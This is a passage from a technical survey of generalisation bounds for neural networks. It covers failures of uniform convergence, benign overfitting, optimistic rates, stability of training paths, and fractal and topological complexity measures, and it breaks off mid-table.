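1. Choose a collection of samples that has probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Train on each sample in the collection, and gather the resulting hypotheses.
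3. Find the largest difference |L(h) − L_S(h)| between expected loss and loss on S, over every gathered hypothesis h and every sample S in the collection.

The tightest bound is the smallest value that any choice of collection gives. A norm ball, or any other fixed set containing these hypotheses, gives a value at least as large.

Step 3 pairs each hypothesis with every sample in the collection, including samples that did not produce it. Uniform convergence requires this because the guarantee must hold for all the hypotheses at once on any sample in the collection. Each hypothesis may have its own bad samples, but the collection can leave out only a fraction δ of all samples, and these must be the same for every hypothesis.

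### A linear classifier with a vacuous bound

The main counterexample is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part x₁ equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part x₂ has D independent normal coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, in the direction that raises y times the output. The final weights are

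w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

The score is y times the output, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal adds 2n · 2‖u‖² = 4 to every score.

The noise's contribution to the score depends on whether the example was in the training set. The vector w₂ is a sum of 1,000 nearly perpendicular noise vectors, each with squared length 32, so its squared length is about 32,000. For a new example, w₂·x₂ has mean 0 and variance 32,000 × 32/1,000,000, or about 1. For a training example, w₂ includes the example's own noise vector, which adds its squared length of 32 to the score. If we negate that example's noise, the 32 becomes −32.

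| Example | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Training, noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier is right on every training example and wrong on only about 4 in 100,000 new ones. But it is wrong on all 1,000 training examples once their noise is negated.

The negated sample S′ is as likely as S, because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero. Suppose a collection of samples has probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/4. A random S is outside the collection with probability at most δ, and the same is true of S′, so both are inside with probability at least 1/2. For almost every S, the classifier trained on S also has test error at most ε and misclassifies all of S′, so at least one S meets all these conditions.

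Step 3 pairs the classifier trained on that S with S′. Its loss on S′ is 1 and its expected loss is at most ε, so the difference is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.00004, the tightest possible bound only guarantees an error rate of at most 99.996%. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the 1 − ε lower bound for any ε whenever D is at least a constant times the larger of n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε).

Localisation in the 2005 sense does not help either. Suppose we negate the noise of only some of the examples in S and train on the altered sample. This sample is again as likely as the original, and the resulting classifier is wrong on exactly the chosen examples in S. The algorithm's outputs can therefore produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on S, just like a class that fits any labels. When δ is small, nearly all of these functions already have an expected loss below ε, so the fixed point is close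 to 1/2, as in the previous section.

The example also reproduces the growth of the norms. The weights have length 6√n for n examples, which is about 190 when n is 1,000. A standard Rademacher bound for linear classifiers multiplies this length by the length of the inputs and divides by √n and the margin. The factors of √n cancel, so the bound is about 0.94 before constants for any number of examples.

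### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained in the usual way. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates. One class was spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n examples, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

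They built the bad sample by moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so this sample is as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even when the sample had about 60,000 points.

Pictures of the decision boundary suggest why. The boundary bends away from each training point, far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. That point is only 0.1 from the training point, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so new points seldom fall in the distorted regions.

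From these examples, Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that stochastic gradient descent finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations that depend on the training sample. The large-scale shape determines the test error, and the fluctuations make uniform convergence fail.

### The scope of the argument

Uniform convergence fails in the 2019 argument because of good classifiers that do badly on a sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that a guarantee of good performance only has to rule out bad classifiers that do well on the sample. A one-sided bound on L(h) − L_S(h) would be enough for that, and Nagarajan and Kolter agree that their theorem does not apply to such bounds.

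The objection is right, but the usual tools do not produce one-sided bounds. In the symmetrisation proof, random signs and their negatives have the same distribution, so the Rademacher complexity bounds the gap equally in both directions. A large gap in either direction therefore means the complexity must be large. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds (covered in a later section) have the same problem, although researchers usually state them as one-sided.

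The one-sided version of their definition is also too easy to satisfy. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that one can choose the collection to contain only samples on which the algorithm's output has a small expected loss. The one-sided gap is then small for every hypothesis gathered from those samples. Any algorithm that generalises well passes this test, but the argument assumes the good generalisation it was supposed to prove.

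The argument also depends on the data distribution, which must allow a transformation that turns a typical sample into an equally likely one that the trained network misclassifies. Normal distributions and spheres have symmetries that provide such a transformation. Photographs have no obvious symmetry of this kind, and Nagarajan and Kolter offer only the conjecture for deep networks trained on real data. Their results also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

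### Replacing the learned function with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different function. They compare the learned hypothesis ĥ with a simpler surrogate Q and split the generalisation gap into three parts:

L(ĥ) − Lₙ(ĥ) = [L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − Lₙ(Q)] + [Lₙ(Q) − Lₙ(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle bracket. The other two require separate arguments.

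In the linear example, an obvious surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. It makes no errors on any sample, so the last two brackets are zero and the first equals the test error of ĥ. The proof still needs a direct calculation, like the one that gave 4 ± 1, to show that the noise weights cause few errors on new examples.

Negrea and colleagues give a more general construction that makes the first bracket zero on average. They discard some information about the training sample, redraw the missing part at random, and retrain. The resulting random classifier is the surrogate. Since ĥ is one possible result of this process, ĥ and the surrogate have the same expected risk on average.

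They illustrate it with random strings of bits, labelled by whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned rule is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 40 bits and 1,000 examples, it is wrong on at most 1,000 of about 1.1 trillion strings. Flipping every bit and every label of the training set gives an equally likely sample, and the rule almost always gets every example in that sample wrong. Two-sided uniform convergence therefore fails here too.

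The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and redraws them. It misclassifies the complement of a training string only if the redrawn bits match the originals, which has probability 2^(−k), apart from rare coincidences between strings. For k = 20 this is about one in a million. The surrogates satisfy uniform convergence, and the resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.007 for k = 20 and 0.000005 for k = 30.

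A useful surrogate must retain little enough information about the sample for uniform convergence to hold, while having a training loss that we can bound. If the surrogate is independent of the sample, its expected training loss equals the expected risk of ĥ, so the decomposition only restates the quantity we wanted to bound. The main difficulty for a deep network is choosing a useful surrogate. This is easy in the bit-string example, but so is bounding the risk directly.

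Their other application is linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolator. In 2019 Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler showed that, under certain conditions, the risk of this interpolator approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest risk possible, even though it fits all the noise in the labels. This is called benign overfitting.

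Here the surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Negrea and colleagues proved that these surrogates satisfy two-sided uniform convergence, while the interpolators of the noisy labels do not. They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions than the 2019 work, but adopted the same conditions after Alexander Tsigler found an error. Their bound now essentially matches the 2019 bound. The surrogate therefore shows where uniform convergence enters an existing proof, but it does not extend the result to new cases.

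### Restricting the guarantee to perfect fits

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro studied a regression problem in which one can see why overfitting is harmless. A few signal features, each with variance 1, determine the label up to noise of variance σ². Another D features, where D is much larger than n, are junk features unrelated to the label, each with variance λ/D.

Each example's junk features form a vector with squared length close to λ, and the junk vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The interpolator can therefore fit the noise in each label along that example's own junk vector without disturbing its fit to the others. The junk vector of a new example is nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples, so the noise hardly affects the new prediction. As D grows, the minimum-norm interpolator's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the signal features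 alone. Its risk approaches σ² as long as λ/n approaches zero.

Fitting the noise requires large weights. The interpolator's squared norm is about σ²n/λ, which is 100 for σ² = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 100. Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest two-sided gap in a ball of this size grows without limit, at least as fast as √(n/λ). In this example √(n/λ) is 10, although the interpolator's own risk approaches 1.

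Uniform convergence can still fail when the hypothesis class contains only the algorithm's typical outputs. Suppose for simplicity that there are no signal features, so the labels are pure noise with variance σ². If we negate all the junk features and train again, the new weights fit every label y on the negated inputs, so they predict −y on the original ones. Their average squared error on the original sample is the average of (2y)², or about 4σ², while their expected loss is close to σ². A uniform bound must therefore be at least about 3σ². An interpolator has zero training error, so the gap between its risk and its training error equals its risk, and a bound this large cannot show that the risk is close to σ².

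However, the retrained weights do not fit the original sample perfectly, since their loss on it is 4σ². Zhou and colleagues therefore required the guarantee to hold only for weights with norm at most B and zero training loss, a set that depends on the sample. Learning theory has long used the same restriction for problems without noise, as in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's procedure from 2000. Researchers had thought it unsuitable for noisy problems because they expected a function that fits noise perfectly to generalise badly.

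The restricted guarantee is exact. Among interpolators whose norm is at most α times the minimum, the largest risk approaches α²σ². The proof compares an arbitrary interpolator w with the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ.

1. Both fit the data exactly, so their difference v has no effect on the training predictions. It is perpendicular to ŵ, because otherwise we could shorten ŵ without changing the fit.
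2. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² is at most (α² − 1)‖ŵ‖², or about (α² − 1)σ²n/λ.
3. A vector that has no effect on the training predictions can change new predictions only slightly. It adds at most about λ/n to the risk per unit of squared length.
4. Multiplying these two quantities gives (α² − 1)σ². Adding the risk of ŵ, which is close to σ², gives α²σ².

An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a risk of at most about 1.21σ². This is useful because training outside linear regression seldom finds the exact minimum norm. Neither a low norm nor a perfect fit guarantees low risk on its own, because the norm ball contains weights with a very large generalization gap, and some interpolators have arbitrarily large norms and risks.

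### The Gaussian-width bound

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to any closed and bounded set K of weight vectors. It measures K by its Gaussian width W, the average, over a random normal input x, of the largest |w·x| for w in K. Dividing W by √n gives the Rademacher complexity of the corresponding linear functions.

The theorem allows one to set aside k directions in which the inputs have large variance. Let W₂ be the width computed from the remaining directions only. In those directions, let ρ be the largest standard deviation of any prediction from K, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true function. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in K with zero training loss satisfies

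L(w) ≤ ((1 + β)/n) · [W₂ + (ρ + τ)√(2 ln(32/δ))]²,

where β = C(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)) for a constant C of at most 66. The theorem requires δ ≤ 1/4 and β ≤ 1.

The main term is W₂²/n. For a ball of radius B it is at most B²T/n, where T is the total variance of the inputs in the remaining directions. Koehler and colleagues also proved that the minimum-norm interpolator has norm at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. Setting B to this value bounds the risk by

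(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²,

apart from lower-order terms. If σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and T = 100, the norm is about 11 at 10,000 examples and the bound is 1.21. At a million examples the norm has grown to about 101, but the bound has fallen to 1.02. A norm that grows with the training set is therefore compatible with a good bound, as long as the bound applies only to interpolators and its constant is exact.

For the risk to approach σ², the inputs must satisfy three conditions as n grows.

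- The number k of high-variance directions must be small compared with n.
- ‖w*‖²T must also be small compared with n, so that the bound above approaches σ².
- The remaining variance must be spread over many more than n directions, so that the interpolator can store noise as in the junk-feature example.

These conditions are slightly more general than those in the 2019 work on benign overfitting. Koehler and colleagues see their approach as more informative than the surrogate argument because it identifies low norm as the reason for good generalisation and covers every low-norm interpolator. They also applied it to interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the Euclidean norm. In the junk-feature problem, the risk of these interpolators also approaches σ², but the logarithm of the number of features must grow faster than n.

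The bound requires strong assumptions: normally distributed inputs, labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, and squared-error loss. Its lower-order terms also shrink slowly. With C = 66, k = 1 and 95% confidence, β drops below 1 only at about 32,500 examples and is still 0.18 at a million. The proof depends on special properties of normal variables, although Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for other data.

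### Optimistic rates

A network rarely has exactly zero training loss, and one that stops early may be far from it. An "optimistic rate" covers such cases with a bound that becomes smaller as the training loss falls. In 2010 Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved a bound of the form

L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + c(√(Lₙ(h)·R²) + R²)

for every h in a class with Rademacher complexity R. Theorem 5.2 of the 2005 paper by Bartlett and colleagues has the same form, with the lowest risk L* in place of Lₙ(h) and the fixed point r* in place of R². Both results are a kind of localisation by loss, because they give functions with a small loss a much better guarantee than the rest of the class.

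A large c does little harm in classical problems, because R² falls as 1/n and the extra terms eventually become negligible. In benign overfitting, R² does not fall to zero, because a ball large enough to contain the interpolator has an R² of about σ². A bound with c = 2 would therefore stay at about 2σ² however much data we had. The 2010 proof gives a factor of 200,000·log³n, or about 160 million at 10,000 examples.

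Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduced this factor to exactly 1 for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Up to lower-order terms, every w in the class satisfies

L(w) ≤ (√Lₙ(w) + R)².

When the training loss is zero, this bound is the Gaussian-width bound. For other predictors, it shows how training loss and norm trade off. The true weights w* have a training loss of about σ² and, under the conditions above, a norm small enough to make R negligible. The interpolator has no training loss, but its R is about σ. The bound is therefore about σ² for both predictors.

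Suppose we minimise the training loss subject to a limit on the norm, and gradually raise the limit from ‖w*‖ until the fit is perfect. The training loss falls and the norm rises, but the risk stays close to σ² throughout. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues tested this with 600 examples and 12,000 low-variance features. The risk was nearly flat once the norm exceeded ‖w*‖, and the bound stayed close to the risk for every strength of regularisation.

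The same theory covers ordinary least squares, which cannot interpolate when there are fewer features than examples. With half as many features as examples, the training loss is about σ²/2 and the bound gives a risk of about 2σ², which matches the exact formula. However, a uniform convergence argument that uses only the training loss can determine the risk only to within about n^(−1/4), whereas the risk fluctuates by about n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

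In the classical localisation theory of 2005, the fixed point falls as the sample grows, but here the complexity stays near σ² for interpolators of noisy data. The bound is useful only because its constant is exact and no predictor can have a risk below σ².

### Bounds that see only the learned model

Bartlett and Long proved a limit on excess-risk bounds that applies whether or not the bounds use uniform convergence. It covers bounds that depend only on the learned weights, the number of examples and the confidence level, so they may use any norm of the weights but not the training data or the distribution. The bounds must also be valid for a broad range of distributions and must not get much worse when the number of examples grows by up to a factor of two.

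For every such bound, there are regression problems with normally distributed inputs where the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk at most of order 1/√n, but the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half. When the confidence level is high, this happens for most sample sizes.

The proof compares two problems that produce the same learned weights. For about 1,000 distinct examples, it works as follows.

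1. Draw 2,000 inputs from a normal distribution, and let the first problem consist of these inputs only. Each time one of them appears, its label has fresh noise.
2. Draw a sample of about 1,386 examples. On average it contains about 1,000 distinct inputs, of which about 693 appear exactly once.
3. On an input that appeared once, the interpolator repeats that noisy label. A test label for the same input has different noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ². These inputs make up 35% of the problem, so the excess risk is at least about 0.35σ².
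4. Replace the repeated examples of each input with a single example whose label is their average. This does not change the learned weights.
5. In the second problem, every input is a new draw from the normal distribution, and each label is the average of a random number of noisy labels. A sample of the right size from this problem looks exactly like the shortened sample from step 4.

The learned weights therefore have the same distribution in both problems. In the first problem, the test inputs include training inputs on which the interpolator memorised noise, so the excess risk is high. In the second, test inputs almost never coincide with training inputs, and the overfitting is benign. A bound that depends only on the weights has the same distribution in both problems, so it must be large for both.

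Koehler and colleagues explain why their theorem does not contradict this result. Their bound uses the zero training loss, which Bartlett and Long's bounds cannot use. In the first problem, repeated inputs usually have conflicting labels, so no function of the inputs can fit the whole sample exactly, and the training loss distinguishes the two problems. The Gaussian-width bound also uses the variance of the inputs and assumes that they are normally distributed, an assumption that is false in the first problem.

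A bound for noisy interpolation must therefore use more than the learned weights. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) contains further impossibility theorems, which a later section covers.

### Forms of uniform convergence that survive

Two-sided guarantees over a set fixed before the data arrive cannot explain generalisation in these examples, even if the set contains only the algorithm's own outputs. Two alternatives remain. One applies two-sided uniform convergence to a surrogate and controls the difference by other means. The other gives a one-sided guarantee for functions with a small norm and a small training loss on the actual sample. In noisy problems, the second also needs an exact constant, which researchers had proved by 2021 for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues described deep networks as a remaining challenge.

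Norm and training error are not enough to guarantee low test error, even for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. If we reverse its signal weights and leave its noise weights unchanged, the norm stays the same, and the scores become about 32 − 4 = 28 on the training examples and −4 ± 1 on new ones. The reversed classifier makes no training errors but misclassifies about 99.996% of new examples. Any guarantee that holds for every classifier in the norm ball with zero training error must hold for this one too, so it is nearly vacuous even if it is one-sided.

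The real classifier has training scores close to 36, and requiring such scores of every classifier in the set would exclude the reversed one. The definition of a useful set for this problem must therefore use information about how training fitted the sample, beyond the size of the weights and the number of errors.

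## Complexity of the training path

A set can reflect how training fitted the sample only if the set itself depends on the sample. The most direct choice is the training path W, which contains the weights that the algorithm visits during one run. A path of a million steps contains a million networks, a tiny part of a class that can fit any labels. Several groups have tried to bound the largest generalisation gap on the path,

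sup [L(w) − Lₙ(w)],

with the supremum over all w in W. Such a bound covers every point at which training might stop, even if the stopping rule uses the data. But W is a data-dependent hypothesis set, meaning that another sample would have produced another set, and the standard Rademacher bound does not allow this.

### Why symmetrisation fails

The standard bound fails if W contains only the final network. A single function has Rademacher complexity zero, so the bound would make the expected gap of every training method at most zero, but the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of 0.90.

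The proof fails where symmetrisation exchanges a training example zᵢ with a ghost example z′ᵢ. For a fixed class, the exchange changes nothing else. But if W came from training on the sample, the exchange also changes the training set, and training would have followed another path. The two examples are no longer interchangeable because the algorithm used zᵢ but not z′ᵢ to produce W.

### Retraining on swapped samples

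Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) repaired the proof in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* by letting the hypothesis set change with each swap. They take two independent samples S and T of n examples each, and draw n random signs. Wherever the sign is −1, they replace the example in S with the corresponding example from T. The algorithm produces a hypothesis set from this mixed sample. Their Rademacher complexity R° is the highest correlation between the signs and the losses on T over all hypotheses in that set, averaged over the samples and signs.

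For a single trained network, twice R° is the expected loss on new examples minus the expected loss on training examples, because an example from T has a minus sign if it was in the training set and a plus sign if it was not. For the random-label network this difference is about 0.90 instead of zero. The repaired measure is correct, but in this case it only restates the gap we wanted to bound.

The main theorem also needs the set to be stable. A family of hypothesis sets is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the set only slightly: every hypothesis in the old set must have a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most β on every possible example. Then, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the set satisfies

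L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + 2R° + (1 + 2βn)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A fixed class has β = 0, which gives the standard bound. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.037 for β = 1/n but 2.5 for β = 0.01. The factor arises because changing one example changes the training average by at most 1/n, and switching to the counterpart changes both the expected loss and the training loss by at most β.

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, object that evaluating R° would require training on exponentially many mixed samples. One could estimate the average from a few random mixtures, but this would need a second sample, which could serve as an ordinary test set instead. They also point out that the definition leaves out the algorithm's randomness, such as batch order.

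Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, use a similar construction for the final network only. Given two samples of n examples, they form all 2ⁿ mixtures by choosing the i-th example from one sample or the other, train on each mixture, and collect the trained networks in one set. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of this set on one of the two samples. The expected generalisation gap of the trained network is at most twice the average of this complexity. For a randomised algorithm, they fix the random choices and apply the theorem to the resulting deterministic algorithm.

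This set is much smaller than the one in Nagarajan and Kolter's tightest uniform convergence bound, which also included classifiers trained on a negated sample. It is also an ordinary set once we know the two samples, so standard tools apply. If N small balls of radius ε cover the set, and the loss changes by at most L times the change in the weights, its complexity is at most

Lε + √(2 ln N/n).

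Using a separate ball for each of the 2ⁿ networks would give a bound of √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, which is vacuous. The bound is useful only if most mixtures lead to nearly the same few networks. Sachs and colleagues show that this happens for stochastic gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses, with a bound that does not depend on the number of weights. Neural networks do not have such losses, and the condition cannot be checked directly, since even 20 examples give about a million mixtures. The condition is also harder to meet in the high-probability version of the theorem, which replaces the average over pairs of samples with the largest value any pair can produce.

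### A prior over paths

*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that doesn't require retraining. It uses a prior, a probability distribution over possible paths that is chosen before seeing the data. A path drawn from the prior is independent of the sample, so symmetrisation works for it. The real path comes from a distribution that depends on the sample, so the bound includes a term for the difference between that distribution and the prior. This extends the PAC-Bayes theorem, which the next section explains, from single networks to sets of networks.

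For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ the largest gap on the path is at most

2 Rad(W) + (I + ln(1/δ))/λ + 9λ/(8n).

The information term I is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability density under training to its density under the prior. Rad(W) uses the actual path and training sample, so a single run determines it. With the best λ, the last two terms add up to √(4.5(I + ln(1/δ))/n).

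Rad(W) is small for any real training run. By the usual bound for finite sets, a path of T networks has complexity at most √(2 ln T/n). For a million steps on 50,000 images, this limit is 0.024, so the first term is at most 0.047, whether the labels are random or true. At 95% confidence, the bound can be as large as the random-label gap of 0.90 only if I is at least about 8,000. For the same network on true labels, where the gap is 0.14, I could be as small as 100. The complexity of the path hardly differs between the two runs, so any explanation of why only one generalises must come from the information term.

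*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reports that no usable bound on this term exists for deep networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or the Adam optimiser. Earlier papers instead used total mutual information, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the dependence between data and path can raise the probability of an event. Sachs and colleagues object that this quantity can be infinite, for example when full-batch gradient descent starts from fixed weights, because the data then completely determine the path.

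Adding noise makes the information term manageable. Langevin dynamics is a continuous-time version of gradient descent with Gaussian noise of size σ added throughout. Dupuis and colleagues prove that the expected largest gap on its path is at most of order

√((1/(nσ²)) ∫ E‖∇Lₙ(w(t))‖² dt).

The bound grows with the size of the training gradients. It also grows with the length of training, unless the gradients shrink quickly. If the gradients stay the same, halving the noise doubles the bound, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for an algorithm with almost no added noise.

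### Random set stability

Tuci and colleagues replace the information term with a stability condition that includes the algorithm's randomness. Suppose two samples differ in J examples, and the algorithm makes the same random choices on both. A rule then selects a network from the training path from the first sample. The algorithm is βₙ-random-set-stable if, whatever the rule, the second path always contains a counterpart whose loss on any given example differs from the selected network's by at most Jβₙ, on average over the random choices. The counterpart may come from a different training step.

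Their central lemma bounds the expected largest gap on the path by

2 E Rad_J(W) + 2Jβₙ,

where Rad_J(W) is the Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples. The number J can be any divisor of n. The proof restores the independence that symmetrisation needs:

1. Divide the n training examples into groups of J.
2. For one group, imagine replacing its J examples with new ones and retraining. Stability provides a counterpart, on the new path, of the network with the largest gap.
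3. Moving to the counterpart changes the expected loss and the training loss by at most Jβₙ each, which gives the term 2Jβₙ.
4. The new path did not use the group's original examples, so they behave like fresh data. Symmetrisation gives twice the complexity of the path on J examples.
5. Repeat this for every group and average the results.

The retraining takes place only in the proof. If W contains only the final network, then J = 1 gives a gap of at most 2βₙ, which is the classical stability bound up to a factor of two. For a fixed class, βₙ = 0 and J = n gives the usual Rademacher bound.

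In between, a larger J reduces the first term and increases the second. For a path of T networks the total is at most

2√(2 ln T/J) + 2Jβₙ.

Setting J = βₙ^(−2/3) makes both 1/√J and Jβₙ equal to βₙ^(1/3), so the bound is of order βₙ^(1/3), up to the logarithm of T. If βₙ = 1/n, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual 1/√n. With 50,000 examples and 500 steps, the bound is about 0.25.

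Tuci and colleagues estimated this bound for a small vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches, and for GraphSAGE, a network for graph data. They trained the ViT on CIFAR-100 and GraphSAGE on a version of MNIST, both to convergence, and then fine-tuned each network for 500 steps on new data. To estimate βₙ, they replaced 50 training examples, retrained, and compared losses on 500 held-out examples.

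| Network | Learning rate | Batch size | Estimated βₙ | Largest gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | higher | 64 | 0.00047 | 10.2% | 104% |
| ViT | higher | 128 | 0.00055 | 12.8% | 105% |
| ViT | lower | 64 | 0.00022 | 7.2% | 68% |
| ViT | lower | 128 | 0.00022 | 6.4% | 69% |
| GraphSAGE | higher | 64 | 0.00026 | 5.5% | 76% |
| GraphSAGE | higher | 128 | 0.00026 | 5.2% | 76% |
| GraphSAGE | lower | 64 | 0.00006 | 4.6% | 48% |
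| GraphSAGE | lower | 128 | 0.00008 | 4.8% | 49% |

The bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps. This is much tighter than the norm bounds for deep networks, which were often many orders of magnitude too large. Six of the eight bounds are below 100%. The two vacuous ones match the formula above with J = 50. With J = 250, which matches the last two rows, they would fall to 68% and 72%.

However, these numbers are estimates, not guarantees. The theorem needs βₙ to hold on every possible example, including inputs near the decision boundary, where replacing a few training examples can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that checking 500 examples makes the estimate optimistic. The results also cover only 500 steps of fine-tuning from a trained network, and the bound applies to the average over samples, not to a particular run.

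Theory gives much less favourable values of βₙ. Tuci and colleagues bound it by summing the instability of every training step. For smooth convex losses the sum is of order T²/n, so doubling the training length T quadruples it. For non-convex losses they prove stability when the step size at step k is proportional to 1/k, but they do not prove it for Adam, the optimiser used in their experiments.

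### Fractal and topological measures

Geometric measures of a training path account for the distances between its networks, which a simple count ignores. If a thousand consecutive steps barely move the weights, the resulting networks together contribute about as much complexity as one network.

In 2020 Şimşekli and colleagues proposed measuring the complexity of the training path by its fractal dimension. The basic version of this dimension describes how quickly the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover a set grows as δ shrinks. A line segment needs about 1/δ balls and a filled square about 1/δ², so their dimensions are 1 and 2. A fractal can have a dimension between whole numbers. Şimşekli and colleagues modelled stochastic gradient descent as a continuous-time process with occasional large jumps, whose path can be a fractal.

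Leroux and colleagues give a bound of √((2d ln n + ln(1/δ))/n) for a fixed set of dimension d, assuming losses lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the weights. Here δ is now the failure probability. With n = 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.07 for d = 10 and 27 for d = 1.6 million, the number of weights in the Inception network. A training path depends on the data, so its bound also needs an information term.

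Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, estimate the dimension of the training path with persistent homology, which tracks how the pieces of a set join up as one links points farther and farther apart. For connected pieces, this is equivalent to building the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight edges that connects all the points. They sample more and more points from the path and measure how fast the tree's length grows. If the length grows as m^s for m points, the dimension is 1/(1 − s). For points on a line segment, the length is nearly constant, so s = 0 and the dimension is 1. For points spread over a square, the length grows as √m, so s = 1/2 and the dimension is 2.

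A path with finitely many points has dimension zero, because the number of balls needed to cover it stops growing once each point has its own. The estimates therefore describe an idealised continuous path. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies random set stability to a random attractor, the set of weights that training approaches in the long run, which can be a fractal.

In 2024 Andreeva and colleagues introduced two measures that work directly on finite paths. The first is the weighted lifetime sum E, which adds up the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, each raised to a power α between 0 and 1. The second is positive magnitude, which estimates the number of distinct points at a chosen scale s. It assigns a weight b(v) to each point v on the path so that, for every point u,

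Σ e^(−s‖u − v‖)·b(v) = 1,

and then adds up the positive weights. For two points at distance r the total is 2/(1 + e^(−sr)). This is close to 1 if the points nearly coincide and close to 2 if they are far apart.

Both measures enter the bounds through a logarithm. In Leroux and colleagues' version for lifetime sums, with α = 1 and losses that change no faster than the weights, the complexity term is 2√(2 ln(1 + 4E√n)/n), where E is the length of the tree. If E = 5 and n = 50,000, the term is 0.037, about the same as the value from counting 5,000 steps. Making the tree ten times shorter reduces it only to 0.031. Geometry can therefore improve the numerical bound only slightly, and these measures are of interest mostly for their correlation with the gap.

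Tuci and colleagues prove versions of these bounds that have no information term and multiply the geometric complexity by βₙ^(1/3). If βₙ falls as n grows, the same gap should go with a larger lifetime sum at larger n. They fine-tuned the two networks for 5,000 steps with four learning rates, four batch sizes and five sample sizes. As predicted, the lifetime sum rose more steeply with the gap when n was larger, but the correlation between them weakened, especially for GraphSAGE.

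### Experiments against fractal dimension

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, 2024) tested whether the dimension predicts the gap or merely reflects the training settings. They trained each network to convergence, continued for 5,000 steps, and estimated the dimension of those steps with persistent homology. They used both the Euclidean distance between weights and the average absolute difference in loss on the training examples, a distance that Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli introduced in 2023.

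The table shows rank correlations with the gap across six learning rates and six batch sizes. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Norm of final weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
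| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

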